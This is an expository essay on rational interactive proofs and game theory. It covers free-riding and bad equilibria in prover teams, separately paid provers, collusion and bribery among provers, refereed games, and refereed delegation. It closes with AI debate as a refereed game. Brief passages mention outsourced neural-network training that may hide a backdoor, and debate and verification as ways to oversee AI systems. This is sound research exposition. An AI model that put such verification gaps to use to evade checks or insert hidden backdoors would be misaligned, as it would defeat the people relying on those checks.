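The utility gap measures what the whole team loses by giving a wrong answer. Suppose a false "yes" loses the team 1/6 of a $100 budget, or $16.67. If ten provers share the payment equally, each loses only 1/60 of the budget, or $1.67. With n provers, where n is the input length, each loses only 1/(6n) of the budget, even though the team's gap stays constant. An unequal split can raise one prover's loss only by lowering the losses of others.

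Fixed shares give all the provers the same ranking of plans only if every share is positive. A prover with no share earns nothing under any plan, so he has no reason to prefer the truth. This would be a serious problem if he were the second prover, whose answers are supposed to keep the first one honest.

Chen and colleagues showed that two provers are enough for any problem in MRIP, so a loss never has to be split more than two ways. If two provers split the payment equally, each loses at least 1/12 when the team gives a false "yes" in the simple protocol.

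*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) considers the same kind of pay in a company, where each employee receives a basic salary plus a fixed fraction of the profit. Any positive fraction makes an employee rank decisions the same way the company does. Groves says in a footnote that one might reasonably expect a larger fraction to motivate people more, but that economic theory usually ignores this by assuming that a producer will go after even an extra penny. An MRIP protocol with an exponential gap relies on the same assumption for amounts far smaller than a penny.

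Groves compares profit-sharing with a scheme that pays each employee only if he makes the best decision. The second scheme penalizes only the people who perform badly, but the head of the organization has to know what the best decisions were. A verifier can't usually pay provers this way, because it hired them to find an answer it couldn't work out. If two provers contradict each other, it knows that at least one is wrong, but often not which one. Under fixed shares, the mistake reduces both provers' payments.

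### When the work costs money

In Chen and colleagues' model, computing costs the provers nothing. Suppose that ten provers split the payment equally, and that the first has to spend $5 on computing to find the right answer, without which the team will lose $16.67. The team would gain $11.67 if he did the work. But his share of the $16.67 is $1.67, so doing the work would leave him $3.33 worse off. Economists call it free-riding if he skips the work, because he saves the full $5 while the others bear most of the loss.

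If only one prover has expensive work to do, the team can solve the problem by giving him a larger share. Here, anything above 30% would be enough. The problem is harder when several provers have to work. Suppose two provers each do half of a calculation, and the verifier pays the team $10 for each half that is right. Doing a half properly costs a prover $6, so the team makes a profit of $8 if both work. But a prover who gets half of every payment would spend $6 to earn another $5. Each would need more than 60% of every payment to make the work worthwhile.

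No other way of dividing the total would help, as long as the provers share out all the money and the split depends only on the total. If the payment drops from $20 to $10, someone has shirked, but no one can tell who from the total. To deter both provers, the rule has to cut each one's pay by at least $6, or $12 altogether, but the team has lost only $10.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that this is a general problem for groups that divide everything they produce. Each member can work a little more or a little less, and the others see only the total output. When everyone is working the amount that is best for the group, a member who works slightly less saves effort worth about as much as the output the group loses. To deter every member from doing this, each of them has to lose about $1 when output falls by $1. But if the group always divides exactly what it produces,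 the members lose only $1 between them, so they can't each lose $1. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives the full proof and fills some gaps in the original.

Holmstrom's solution is to bring in someone who can keep part of the money. In Border's version, each member gets a fixed bonus if the group's output reaches a target, and nothing if it doesn't. In the example, each prover could get $7 if both halves are right, and someone outside the team would get the remaining $6. A prover who expects the other to work then makes a profit of $1 by working too. Holmstrom suggests that this gives firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships in which the workers divide all the output.

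The verifier is outside the team and sets the total payment, so it could pay $20 if both halves are right and nothing otherwise. With equal shares, a prover would then earn $10 for $6 of work, if the other prover also did his half. So although free-riding limits what provers can achieve by dividing a given payment among themselves, the verifier can reduce free-riding by changing the payment.

*Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) finds that small teams can still write more efficient contracts than large teams when the employer sees only the joint output, and reports that data from a US population survey are consistent with this. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) finds that Holmstrom's solution does not always work for people who dislike risk. Rational proofs avoid this complication by assuming that provers care only about their average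 payment.

Another weakness of the all-or-nothing payment is that both provers may shirk, even though both would be better off if they both worked. If one prover expects the other to shirk, working would cost him $6 and earn him nothing, so he shirks too.

### How a team can get stuck on a wrong answer

The same thing can happen in the simple protocol for NEXP, even when computing is free and the provers share every payment equally. Suppose again that the map has a valid colouring. The second prover's plan is to spoil the classical proof, for example by sending a meaningless reply that the verifier always rejects. The team then earns the following:

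| | The second prover would answer properly | The second prover would spoil the proof |
|---|---|---|
| The first prover says "yes" | 1 | 0 |
| The first prover says "no" | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the first prover expects the second to spoil the proof, he does better by saying "no". The verifier then pays 1/2 and asks no questions, so the second prover's plan can't affect the payment. Neither prover can gain by changing only his own plan, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. The team earns 1/2 when it could have earned 1, and the verifier gets the wrong answer.

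More generally, suppose the first prover thinks the proof will succeed with probability q. The team earns q on average if he says "yes" and 1/2 if he says "no", so he should say "yes" only if q is above 1/2. His share of the payment multiplies both amounts, so a larger share doesn't change his decision.

The verifier can lower this threshold by paying less for "no". If it repeats the classical proof five times, so that a false claim almost never passes, it could pay as little as 0.05 for "no". The first prover would then say "yes" even if he thought the team had only a 6% chance of passing. But a false "yes" might cost the team less than 0.05. The first prover would also still say "no" if he were certain that the second prover would spoil the proof. Raising the penalty for a failed proof raises the threshold. In the version used in *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, each prover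 loses 1 if the proof fails and the threshold is 3/4, although the paper's stricter equilibrium concept rules out the bad outcome.

This problem makes only the answer "no" unreliable. If the map has no valid colouring, "yes" earns at most 1/3 whatever the second prover does, so the first prover always does better by saying "no". The verifier can therefore rely on a "yes" even if the provers choose their plans separately, but a "no" might mean only that the first prover doesn't trust the second.

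A team with a valid colouring may answer "no" and settle for a payment of 1/2 if each prover takes the other's plan as given. This undermines the main advantage of paid teams over classical ones, which is that the verifier can accept a "no" without proof.

Chen and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the provers choose the whole plan together. Their definition of an MRIP protocol requires the right answer only from plans with the highest expected payment, and the plan in which the first prover says "no" isn't one of them. They also describe maximizing the team's expected payment as equivalent to each prover maximizing his own under fixed shares. That is true if each prover chooses among complete plans for the team, but not if he can choose only his own part.

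### What economists mean by a team

The assumption that provers plan together is close to economists' definition of a team. Radner (2018), who developed team theory with Jacob Marschak, defines a team as a group of decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. He places team theory between single-person decision theory under uncertainty and game theory. In Pratt and Zeckhauser's account, a central authority works out in advance what each member should do and say for every piece of information he might receive. In an MRIP protocol, the provers do this themselves before the questioning starts, and the verifier's private questions give them different information.

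Team theorists call a plan person-by-person optimal if no member can improve the result alone. Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos (2025) note in *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* that when all the members have the same objective, this is the same as a Nash equilibrium. Every plan that is best for the team meets the condition, but worse plans may too. Finding an equilibrium therefore doesn't establish that a team has found its best plan, as *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) points out. Worse plans could also be equilibria in Groves's analysis of profit-sharing, since he requires the best plan to be an equilibrium but not the only one.

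Under some conditions, a team can't get stuck. Xu and colleagues mention convexity as one property that such results use. Roughly, the payment should look like a single smooth hill, so that anyone who isn't at the top can go higher by changing one member's decision. The payment in the simple protocol doesn't have this shape. If the first prover says "yes" with probability a and the second would make the proof succeed with probability b, the team earns on average

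ab + (1 − a)/2.

At a = 0 and b = 0, the payment is 1/2. Raising a alone lowers it, and raising b alone leaves it unchanged. The payment rises above 1/2 only if a is positive and b is greater than 1/2. The team is in a bad equilibrium whenever a is 0 and b is at most 1/2.

### What if the provers have to learn their plan?

Provers who can't plan together might still find the best plan by trial and error. Claus and Boutilier (1998) study this in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, using simple games in which two agents always receive the same reward. Some agents learn only how much each of their own actions tends to earn, ignoring the other agent. Others learn the value of each combination of actions and track how often the other agent chooses each of its own actions. Under certain conditions, including that the agents experiment less and less over time,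 both kinds settle into an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one.

In one of their games, each agent has three actions and a variable penalty k, which is zero or negative:

| | Second agent plays 1 | Second agent plays 2 | Second agent plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent plays 1 | 10 | 0 | k |
| First agent plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| First agent plays 3 | k | 0 | 10 |

The agents earn the most, 10, if they both play 1 or both play 3. But they begin by choosing almost at random, and if the penalty k is −100, an agent that plays 1 or 3 then loses 30 on average, while one that plays 2 gains 2/3. Both soon favor 2 and almost always settle on it, earning only 2. The closer the penalty is to zero, the more likely they are to find one of the best combinations. Agents that learn about combinations have information showing that they could do better, but it doesn't help them much with ordinary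 methods of exploration.

Suppose two provers repeat the simple NEXP protocol on a map with a valid colouring, and each learns only from his own rewards. At the start, the first prover says "yes" one time in ten, and the second makes the proof succeed one time in five. The first prover finds that "yes" earns 0.2 on average and "no" earns 0.5, so he says "yes" less and less often. The second could learn to do better, but he can practise only when the first says "yes".

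In a simple model, each prover adjusts his probability at a rate proportional to how much the team would gain from the change, so a changes at a rate of b − 1/2 and b at a rate of a. By the time the first prover stops saying "yes" altogether, the second prover's success rate has risen only from 20% to about 22%, and the team is stuck with the wrong answer.

If the first prover had started by saying "yes" half the time, the second would have had enough practice. The first would have said "yes" less often for a while, but never less than 40% of the time, and then both probabilities would have risen to 1. In this model, the team finds the best plan whenever a and b start with a sum above 1/2. It can also succeed from a lower sum if the second prover learns fast enough, but from 10% and 20%, he would have to learn more than nine times as fast as the first.

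The team can still escape if the first prover keeps experimenting. Suppose he says "yes" 1% of the time whatever he has learned. The second prover then gains slightly by answering properly, and slowly improves. Once he succeeds more than half the time, "yes" starts to pay better than "no". Claus and Boutilier's agents have no gradual way out when both are playing 2, because an agent that switches alone gets 0 instead of 2. But the provers' escape takes a long time if "yes" is rare, and may never happen if the first prover experiments less and less. Developers who train several AI systems on one shared reward can run into the same problem.

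Claus and Boutilier also tried making the agents more optimistic. In one method, an agent values each action by what it would earn if the other agent gave the best response. This worked badly in their game with k = −10, because the game had two best combinations of actions and the agents couldn't coordinate on one of them. When the agents also considered how likely the other was to give the best response, they reached a best combination every time, though the experiments were preliminary.

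In the simple NEXP protocol, plain optimism would be enough. If the map had a valid colouring, an optimistic first prover who knew what each combination earned would value "yes" at 1 and keep saying it while the second prover learned. If the map had no valid colouring, saying "yes" would earn the team at most 1/3 on average, even with the second prover's best reply, so the first prover would still say "no".

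## What changes when each prover is paid separately?

A team can get stuck on a wrong answer when each prover takes the other's plan as given. In a non-cooperative rational proof (ncRIP), every prover does this by definition. The verifier pays each one separately, and each tries to maximize his own pay. *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* argues that this model describes companies selling computing services better than a team or a pair of opponents does. Separate payment also lets the verifier ask one prover whether another is lying, which it can't do with a team.

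### Paying a prover to find the mistake

The paper opens with the three-colour problem, for a map small enough for one message to hold a colour for every country. The verifier has time to read only a few bits.

1. The verifier asks the first prover whether three colours are enough. If he says no, the game ends.
2. If he says yes, he has to send a colour for every country. The verifier doesn't read them.
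3. The verifier asks the second prover whether the colouring is valid. If he says no, he has to name a border with the same colour on both sides.
4. The verifier looks up the two colours at that border.

| What happens | First prover gets | Second prover gets |
|---|---|---|
| The first prover says no | $1 | nothing |
| He sends a colouring and the second prover approves it | $2 | $1 |
| He sends a colouring and the second prover names a bad border | $0 | $2 |
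| He sends a colouring and the second prover names a border that is fine | $2 | $0 |

We can solve such a game by starting with the last move. The second prover gets $1 for approving the colouring, $2 for naming a bad border, and nothing for a false complaint. He therefore approves a valid colouring and names a bad border if there is one.

The first prover can work all this out. If the map has a valid colouring, he earns $2 by sending it, $1 by saying no, and nothing by sending a bad one. If the map has no valid colouring, any colouring he sends will have a bad border, which the second prover will report, so he does better to say no and take the $1.

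A wrong answer from the first prover therefore costs him at least $1, and the verifier never pays out more than $3 in total. This is true for a map of any size. When a log-time verifier checked a random border by itself, a lie about a large map could cost a prover almost nothing. Now the verifier pays someone else to look. (The example is slightly idealized, since a log-time verifier couldn't copy out the colouring for the second prover. He has to be able to read it for himself.)

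### Which plans selfish provers choose

Working backwards is easy here because the second prover sees everything that has happened. In most protocols, the verifier questions each prover in private, so the second prover doesn't see everything.

The ncRIP protocol for NEXP, which is almost the same as the team protocol, shows the difficulty. If the first prover says no, the verifier pays each prover 1/2. If he says yes, the verifier runs the classical proof and pays each prover 1 if they pass and −1 if they fail. On a map with no valid colouring, an honest first prover says no, so the verifier never runs the classical proof. But the provers still need a plan for it, because whether "no" is the best answer depends on what would have happened after a "yes".

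In an ncRIP protocol, the provers' plans must form a strong sequential equilibrium, which sets two conditions on each prover's replies. In a situation that can arise under the plans, his reply must be the best one given the probabilities he works out from the plans in the usual way. In a situation that the plans rule out, such as a question that should never come up, his reply must be the best one whatever he believes about how he got there. Game theorists have other standard ways to handle such situations, but an ncRIP protocol has to work without them. Sequential equilibrium adds a list of beliefs that must satisfy a consistency condition, and trembling-hand equilibrium assumes that players make each possible mistake with some tiny probability.

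To show that the NEXP protocol has one, the paper has to examine the details of the classical proof. Roughly, the verifier sends the first prover a random line through the space of possible questions and asks for a polynomial that gives the answer at every point on it. The verifier then asks the second prover for the answer at one point on the line, which must match the polynomial's value there. The first prover doesn't know which point was chosen, but if his polynomial agrees with the second prover's planned answers everywhere on the line, it is his best reply whichever point it was.

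Not every game has a strong sequential equilibrium. If the verifier asked a prover to guess which of two rules another prover had broken, the first prover's best guess would depend on his beliefs, so the protocol's designer has to avoid such questions. But given the provers' plans, a computer can check whether they form a strong sequential equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, by testing one decision at a time. For ordinary sequential equilibrium, the same task is NP-hard if the beliefs don't come with the plans.

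This condition removes one of the bad outcomes a team can get stuck in. Suppose a map has a valid colouring, the first prover says no, and the second would make the classical proof fail if it took place. If the first prover would answer properly in that proof, the second would do better by answering properly too, so his plan isn't a best reply. But if both would send nonsense, neither can make the proof succeed alone. Each plan is then a best reply to the other, and the verifier still gets the wrong answer.

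The definition therefore adds a further test, which starts from the smallest parts of the game and works upward. It applies only to self-contained parts, called subforms, in which no prover who acts could confuse his situation with one outside the subform. In each of the smallest subforms, an equilibrium passes only if it pays every prover who acts there at least as much as any other equilibrium would. The same test applies to larger subforms, but it compares only equilibria that passed in all the smaller ones.

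In the NEXP protocol, one such part begins when the first prover says yes. If the map has a valid colouring, provers who answer properly earn 1 each and provers who send nonsense lose 1 each, so they answer properly. The first prover therefore says yes, which earns him 1, rather than no, which earns him 1/2. If the map has no valid colouring, even the best replies pass at most one time in three. Saying yes would then earn each prover at most 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 on average, so the first prover says no.

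A protocol is an ncRIP protocol if at least one equilibrium survives up to the whole game and every such equilibrium gives the verifier the right answer.

Selfishness alone doesn't justify the test. The conference version of *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* calls it crucial, because a prover can't leave a bad equilibrium on his own. But the definition solves this problem by assuming that each prover expects the others to choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. Claus and Boutilier's learning agents often failed to find their best equilibrium, even though they shared every reward. The two provers in the NEXP protocol are in much the same position. They are still a team, since the verifier always pays them equal amounts, and the paper acknowledges that the equal payments are meant to make them coordinate.

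### Where the loss from a lie shows up

For a team, the utility gap measures how much the total payment falls when the answer is wrong. This measure doesn't work for provers who are paid separately, as the colouring game shows. Three colours are not enough for a map of four countries that all border one another. An honest first prover says no, so he earns $1 and the second prover earns nothing. If he sends a bad colouring instead and the second prover approves it, the verifier gets the wrong answer, and the provers earn $2 and $1. The total rises from $1 to $3, and each prover earns more than if both had been honest.

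The second prover has still made a mistake, because he could have had $2 for reporting the bad border. But this loss is visible only in the part of the game that starts when he sees the colouring. The definition of the gap therefore looks inside the game. Let s\* be a surviving equilibrium and s′ any set of plans that gives the wrong answer. The protocol has a gap of α if there is always some self-contained part I that can arise under s′, and some prover j who acts in it and has departed from s\*, such that

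uⱼ(s′ outside I, s\* inside I) − uⱼ(s′) > 1/α.

In the example, I is the part after the bad colouring arrives, j is the second prover, and the difference is $1.

The formula replaces the plans of everyone who acts in that part, not only prover j's, so a prover can't always avoid a loss by this measure on his own. When two provers are stuck on a false "no" in the NEXP protocol because both would send nonsense, each loses 1/2 compared with the good equilibrium, but neither can gain that 1/2 unless the other also changes his plan.

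In the NEXP protocol, each prover loses at least 5/6 for a false "yes" and 1/2 for a false "no". The paper gives 5/6 for both, but an honest "yes" earns 1 and a false "no" earns 1/2. With either figure, the gap in pay between honest and false answers is constant.

### Why a chain of questions stops being a problem

A team that faces adaptive queries may lie about one question to get easier ones later. The ncRIP protocol prevents this with three provers:

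1. The first prover sends the answer bit for the whole problem, along with an answer to every question in the chain.
2. The verifier runs the program with these answers, which tells it what the questions are. If the program's output contradicts the answer bit, it fines the first prover 1, pays the others nothing, and stops.
3. Otherwise, it picks one of the questions at random and runs the NEXP protocol on it with the second and third provers.
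4. It pays the first prover 1 if his answer to that question matches theirs, and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a program asks whether map A has a valid colouring, then asks the same about B and C if the answer is no, or D and E if it is yes. Only D and E have valid colourings. An honest first prover always earns 1. If he says that A has a colouring, the questions become A, D and E. The verifier picks A one time in three, and the other provers then contradict the first prover, so his expected payment is only 2/3.

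A team could make up for the lie about A with the extra pay for D and E. With separate payments, that extra pay goes to the second and third provers, who each earn 1 for a map with a valid colouring and 1/2 for a map without one. They would benefit if the first prover lied, but they can't influence its answer. The verifier chooses their question before they hear it, and their answer affects only the payment for that question.

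The protocol depends heavily on the test for surviving equilibria. The first prover's pay depends on whether he agrees with the other two, not on whether he is right. If the other two settled on a false "no" about some map, he would earn more by repeating it than by telling the truth. The test must cover even questions that never come up, because the first prover decides which ones do based on how the others would answer.

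With a chain of α questions, the first prover loses at least 1/α by giving a false answer when the other two are honest. If the other two lie instead, each loses at least 1/(2α). For 100 questions, this smaller loss is at least 1/200 of a unit, with at most 3 units at stake. By contrast, a team whose payments shrink from one question to the next might lose only about 10⁻³⁰ of a unit by lying about the last question.

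Paying provers separately helps even when a team could solve the same problem without a chain of adaptive queries. If a program makes 1,000 non-adaptive queries, a false "yes" may cost a team as little as 1/6,000. Eleven adaptive queries can replace the 1,000, and if each prover is paid separately, every wrong answer then costs some prover at least 1/22.

Separate pay also simplifies the protocol in which one prover writes out a whole conversation and another confirms part of it. With a team, the verifier had to make the reward tiny to keep the provers from falsifying the record. In the ncRIP version, the prover who writes the record earns nothing if it matches the other prover's answer and loses 1 if it doesn't, while the other prover gets the original payment at full size. The writer gets none of that payment, so he has no reason to make the record look more valuable, though the gap is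 still exponential.

### What the provers can settle

The paper finds the exact class of problems for each kind of gap:

| Utility gap | Team with one payment | Provers with separate payments |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | P^\|\|NEXP[O(1)] | P^NEXP[O(1)], which is the same class |
| Polynomial | P^\|\|NEXP | P^NEXP |
| Exponential | EXP^\|\|NP | EXP^poly-NEXP, which is the same class |

EXP^poly-NEXP is the class of problems that an exponential-time computer can solve with adaptive queries of polynomial length to a NEXP oracle. Adaptivity adds no power here, because the computer has time to make every query of that length in advance.

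*Hausdorff Reductions and the Exponential Hierarchies* notes that EXP^||NP also equals P^NEXP, so the last two classes in the right-hand column are the same. With a polynomial gap, provers paid separately can therefore settle every problem they could settle with an exponential gap. A team may need exponentially small penalties to settle the same problems.

It is an open question whether adaptive queries can always be replaced by non-adaptive ones. *Rational Proofs with Non-Cooperative Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2017), an earlier version of the ncRIP paper, claims an advantage for separate pay only if they can't. For a polynomial gap, this means that P^NEXP must differ from P^||NEXP. A proof of that would also prove that P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, then EXP would equal NEXP, so an exponential-time computer could answer all the oracle queries itself and both classes would equal EXP.

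On an early poster, Chen and colleagues conjectured that cooperative and non-cooperative provers have equal power. This is true for exponential gaps, which are all that the basic definition of a rational proof guarantees. A difference is likely only when lies have to cost provers a noticeable amount.

### Finding the answer without the provers

The paper again shows that these provers can't settle anything harder by having a computer with a NEXP oracle work out the answer without them. For a team, the computer only had to estimate how much the best plan earns. Here it needs an equilibrium close to the surviving one in every part of the game that can arise. The oracle can guess a set of plans and check that it is an equilibrium, but it can't directly check that no other equilibrium is better. The verifier's coin flips may also split the game into exponentially many parts, too many for a polynomial-time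 computer to go through one by one.

The paper's *pruning lemma* deals with the coin flips by merging outcomes that lead to nearly the same payment. It divides the range from −1 to 1 into 8α intervals of length 1/(4α). For each interval, it keeps one outcome whose payment falls in that interval and gives it the combined probability of all such outcomes. If α is 4, a million outcomes shrink to at most 32. Each payment changes by less than 1/16, so the average does too. A lie that used to cost more than 1/4 should still cost more than 1/8, because each of the two averages that determine the cost changes by less than 1/16.

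When the gap is constant, only a constant number of parts and payment intervals remain, so the computer can ask the oracle about every combination at once. It can search by total pay because an equilibrium that is best for every prover must also have the highest total of any equilibrium. When the gap is polynomial, there are too many combinations for this, so the computer finds one equilibrium's total pay by repeatedly halving an interval. It then uses the oracle to find the moves bit by bit and tests them backwards from the end of the game. If the test fails, it tries another interval. Its queries are adaptive because it needs the answer to one to choose the next.

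The pruning lemma also states that an equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium after pruning, but this isn't always true. Suppose the verifier secretly draws a number from one to a million, and a prover can either take a sure 1/2 or guess the number and earn 1 if he is right. He should take the 1/2. Since this plan pays him the same whatever the number is, pruning merges all million draws into one, so in the pruned game he knows the number and should guess it.

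The result for polynomial gaps still holds, because the proof for exponential gaps doesn't use pruning and already limits the provers to P^NEXP. The upper bound for constant gaps does rely on the lemma and seems to need a more careful version of it.

### What happens if the provers pool their pay

All these results assume that each prover cares only about his own payment. In an equilibrium, no prover can gain by changing his plan alone, but several provers might still gain by secretly agreeing to maximize their combined pay.

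Pooling the provers' pay breaks the protocol in the colouring game. On the map of four countries, an honest pair earns $1 in total, but the pair earns $3 if the first prover sends a bad colouring and the second approves it. If they were paid separately, the second prover would report the bad border because he would get $2 instead of $1, but when their pay is pooled, reporting it would reduce the pair's total from $3 to $2.

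Changing the amounts can't fix this. The verifier looks at one border at most, and the second prover chooses it. Whether or not the map has a valid colouring, the pair can bring about any row of the payment table. It can say no, or it can send a bad colouring and then approve it, report it, or complain about a border that is fine. For every map, the pair will choose the row with the largest total, so the verifier learns nothing from its answer. To learn anything from such a pair, the verifier would have to go back to picking the borders it checks.

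A bribe is less dangerous than full pooling in this game. Suppose the first prover offers the second money to approve a bad colouring, but the second can still report it. The second prover gets $1 for approving the colouring and $2 for reporting it, so he would want a bribe of at least $1. Paying it leaves the first prover with at most $1, which is what he would have earned by honestly saying no.

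In the protocol for chains of questions, pooling brings back the temptation that separate pay had removed. This is what the three provers earn together in the example with five maps, if the second and third always answer truthfully:

| Question the verifier picks | First prover tells the truth | First prover lies about A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2 | 0 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 |
| B, or D after the lie | 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
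| C, or E after the lie | 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Average | 2 | 7/3 |

The lie works even though the other two provers expose it whenever the verifier picks A. Those two don't have to say anything false, and their combined gain of 2/3 is larger than the first prover's expected loss of 1/3.

Here even a bribe is enough to make lying profitable for all three provers. Suppose the second and third provers each promise the first prover 3/8 of a unit whenever the verifier asks them about D or E. By lying about A, the first prover raises his expected income from 1 to 7/6, and each of the others gets 7/12 instead of 1/2. They only have to trust one another to pay afterwards.

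The verifier can't reliably prevent this by paying the first prover so much more than the others that the group loses more from an exposed lie than it gains from easier questions, because the others can back up his lie. Suppose that A did have a valid colouring, and that the true answer led to two maps that have no valid colouring, while a false "no" led to two maps that do. If all three provers denied that A has a colouring, the first would lose nothing, however high his pay, because their answers would still match. The other two would earn 5/3 between them on average, instead of 4/3. With separate pay, each of them would want to tell the truth about A once the verifier asked.

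Provers who pool all their pay are a team, even if the verifier pays them separately. A protocol that still works when they do this is therefore an MRIP protocol whose payment is the sum of the individual payments. If a wrong answer must cost the team a polynomial fraction of the budget, then by Chen and colleagues' theorem about teams, the protocol can decide only problems in P^||NEXP. To decide problems outside this class under the same condition, the verifier needs provers who do not share their pay.

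## What can a verifier learn from provers who compete?

Paying provers separately works only while they keep their earnings separate. A verifier can go further and give two provers opposite interests. In a refereed game, a yes-prover argues that the answer to a question is yes, and a no-prover argues that it is no. The verifier acts as a referee, who makes the provers obey the rules and announces a winner, according to *Short Quantum Games*. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.

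The game settles a problem if the prover arguing for the correct answer has a strategy that wins with probability at least 2/3, whatever the other prover does. *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* objects that the verifier must then trust at least one prover always to tell the truth. The requirement is a little weaker than that. One of the two provers is always arguing for the correct answer, so he has a winning strategy, and he will use it if he wants to win and can find the winning moves, even if he doesn't care about honesty.

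Competition removes one weakness of paid teams, which can get stuck on a poor plan because no member can improve it alone. This can't happen when one player's gain is the other's loss, because each player's expected payment is then the same in every equilibrium, as follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928.

### Open games and private ones

Suppose the verifier wants to know who wins a board game under perfect play, and the game always ends after a polynomial number of moves. The verifier can let the two provers play, check that they follow the rules, and see who wins. If the first player has a winning strategy, the prover who argues for the first player will use it. Chandra and Stockmeyer showed that every problem in PSPACE has a refereed game like this, in which both provers see everything. A computer with polynomial memory can find the result of such a game by going through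 every possible continuation, so these games can't decide any problem outside PSPACE.

A single classical prover can also settle all of PSPACE, so the second prover adds no power in an open game. He does make the verifier's work much simpler, because the verifier no longer needs polynomials or random numbers.

The verifier can do more if it questions the provers in private. Feige and Kilian (1997) studied such games, and Chen and colleagues summarize their results. With one question to each prover and one reply from each, the verifier can still decide only problems in PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, it can decide exactly the problems in EXP. One such problem is whether White can force a win from a given position in chess on an n-by-n board with no limit on the number of moves. The game might last for exponentially many moves, so the verifier wouldn't have time to watch the provers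 play it.

*Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008) adds that the class is still EXP if the verifier and provers can exchange quantum messages. For private games with a fixed number of turns greater than two, *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) lists the exact power as an open question.

### Why rivals can do less than a team

A paid team of provers can settle every problem in NEXP, which probably contains problems outside EXP. A small game shows where the difference comes from. The verifier tosses a coin. On heads, it picks a country on a map and asks both provers for its colour. On tails, it picks two neighbouring countries and asks each prover for the colour of a different one. The answers fit if the provers give the same colour for the same country, or different colours for neighbours.

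If the provers are a team that earns 1 when their answers fit, they can earn 1 every time only if the map has a valid colouring with three colours. Finding the team's best plan would therefore solve the three-colour problem, so it is NP-hard when the input lists the whole map. If the input is a short program that describes a map with 2ⁿ countries, finding the best plan is as hard as any problem in NEXP.

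Now suppose the provers are rivals. The yes-prover gets 1 if the answers fit, and the no-prover gets 1 if they don't. If the no-prover picks his colour at random, it fits with probability 1/3 on heads and 2/3 on tails, so the yes-prover wins half the time, whatever he does. The yes-prover can guarantee the same by picking at random. Each prover can therefore expect 1/2 on every map, whether or not it has a valid colouring, so the verifier learns nothing.

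The verifier would learn more from a better game between rivals, but no such game can let it decide problems outside EXP, because a computer can find the best strategy fairly easily. On a map with four countries, the yes-prover's strategy consists of twelve probabilities, one for each colour of each country. For each country the no-prover might hear about, there is a reply that hurts the yes-prover most. The yes-prover has to choose his probabilities to make the sum of these four worst cases as large as possible. Each worst case is the smallest of three amounts, and each amount is a weighted sum of his probabilities. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

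In longer games, a player's probabilities for successive moves multiply, and the problem no longer looks linear. Koller and Megiddo made it linear again by using the probability of each sequence of a player's own moves. Their method works if each player remembers everything he has seen and done, and it takes time polynomial in the size of the game tree. A polynomial-time verifier can create a tree with exponentially many branches, but no more, so the method takes at most exponential time.

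The method fails for a team because the team's expected pay contains products of its members' probabilities, and the team chooses all of those probabilities. If EXP and NEXP differ, a paid team can settle, with a constant gap, some problems that no pair of rivals with perfect memory can settle. Separately paid provers have the same advantage over rivals, under the same condition.

Competing provers are more useful to a verifier if they forget earlier parts of the conversation. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) showed that refereed games with such provers can settle every problem in EXP^NP, the class of problems that an exponential-time computer can solve with adaptive queries to an NP oracle. This class contains everything that paid teams can settle. A forgetful prover is in the same position as several team members who can't talk to each other. The verifier can ask him for the colour of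 a country, wait until he has forgotten the question, and then ask about its neighbour. To be sure his answers are consistent, he has to take them from a fixed table. Chen and colleagues call forgetting a strong assumption, since it makes the provers behave almost like oracles.

### Finding one wrong step among a million

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum adapted refereed games to check computations run on rented servers, a method they call refereed delegation. A client hires two servers to run the same program and accepts the result if they agree. Otherwise, the client has to find out which server is wrong without running the whole program itself.

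Suppose the program takes 2²⁰ steps, or a little over a million. The client asks both servers for the program's state after step 524,288. If the states match, the servers diverged later. If they differ, the servers diverged at or before that step. Either way, the client has halved the number of steps left to search. After 20 halvings, only one step remains, which both servers started in the same state but finished in different states. The client runs that step itself and sees which server is wrong.

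The whole state might fill gigabytes, so the servers send only a short fingerprint of it. Anyone can compute a state's fingerprint, but there is no known practical way to find two states with the same one. For the last step, the servers also reveal the few pieces of memory the step uses, with evidence that these match the fingerprint.

A paid team that lies about one gate in a circuit with 2⁴⁰ gates loses almost nothing. If the provers compete instead, an honest rival would lead the verifier to the false gate by halving the disputed part of the circuit about 40 times, and the liar would lose the whole game. But this works only if at least one prover is honest. If both return the same wrong result, there is no dispute and the verifier checks nothing.

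*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies refereed delegation to machine learning. People often pay outside companies to train or run neural networks, usually with no guarantee that the work is correct. A lazy company might stop training a model early, and a malicious one might give it a hidden backdoor. Refereed delegation requires honest servers to get exactly the same result. This is difficult with neural networks because different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders and so round them differently. Arun and colleagues therefore provide a software library that makes every chip add in the same order. *Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the approach to comparing models, with two competing provers helping a verifier decide which of two models is more accurate.

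### AI debate as a refereed game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through a game in which two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and each system tries to maximize its chance of winning. The aim is to train systems to answer questions that the judge couldn't settle alone.

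If the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm and the debaters play perfectly, debates with polynomially many statements can settle every problem in PSPACE. This restates the theorem about open refereed games. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob points to a half where her count is wrong. She then splits that half, and so on.

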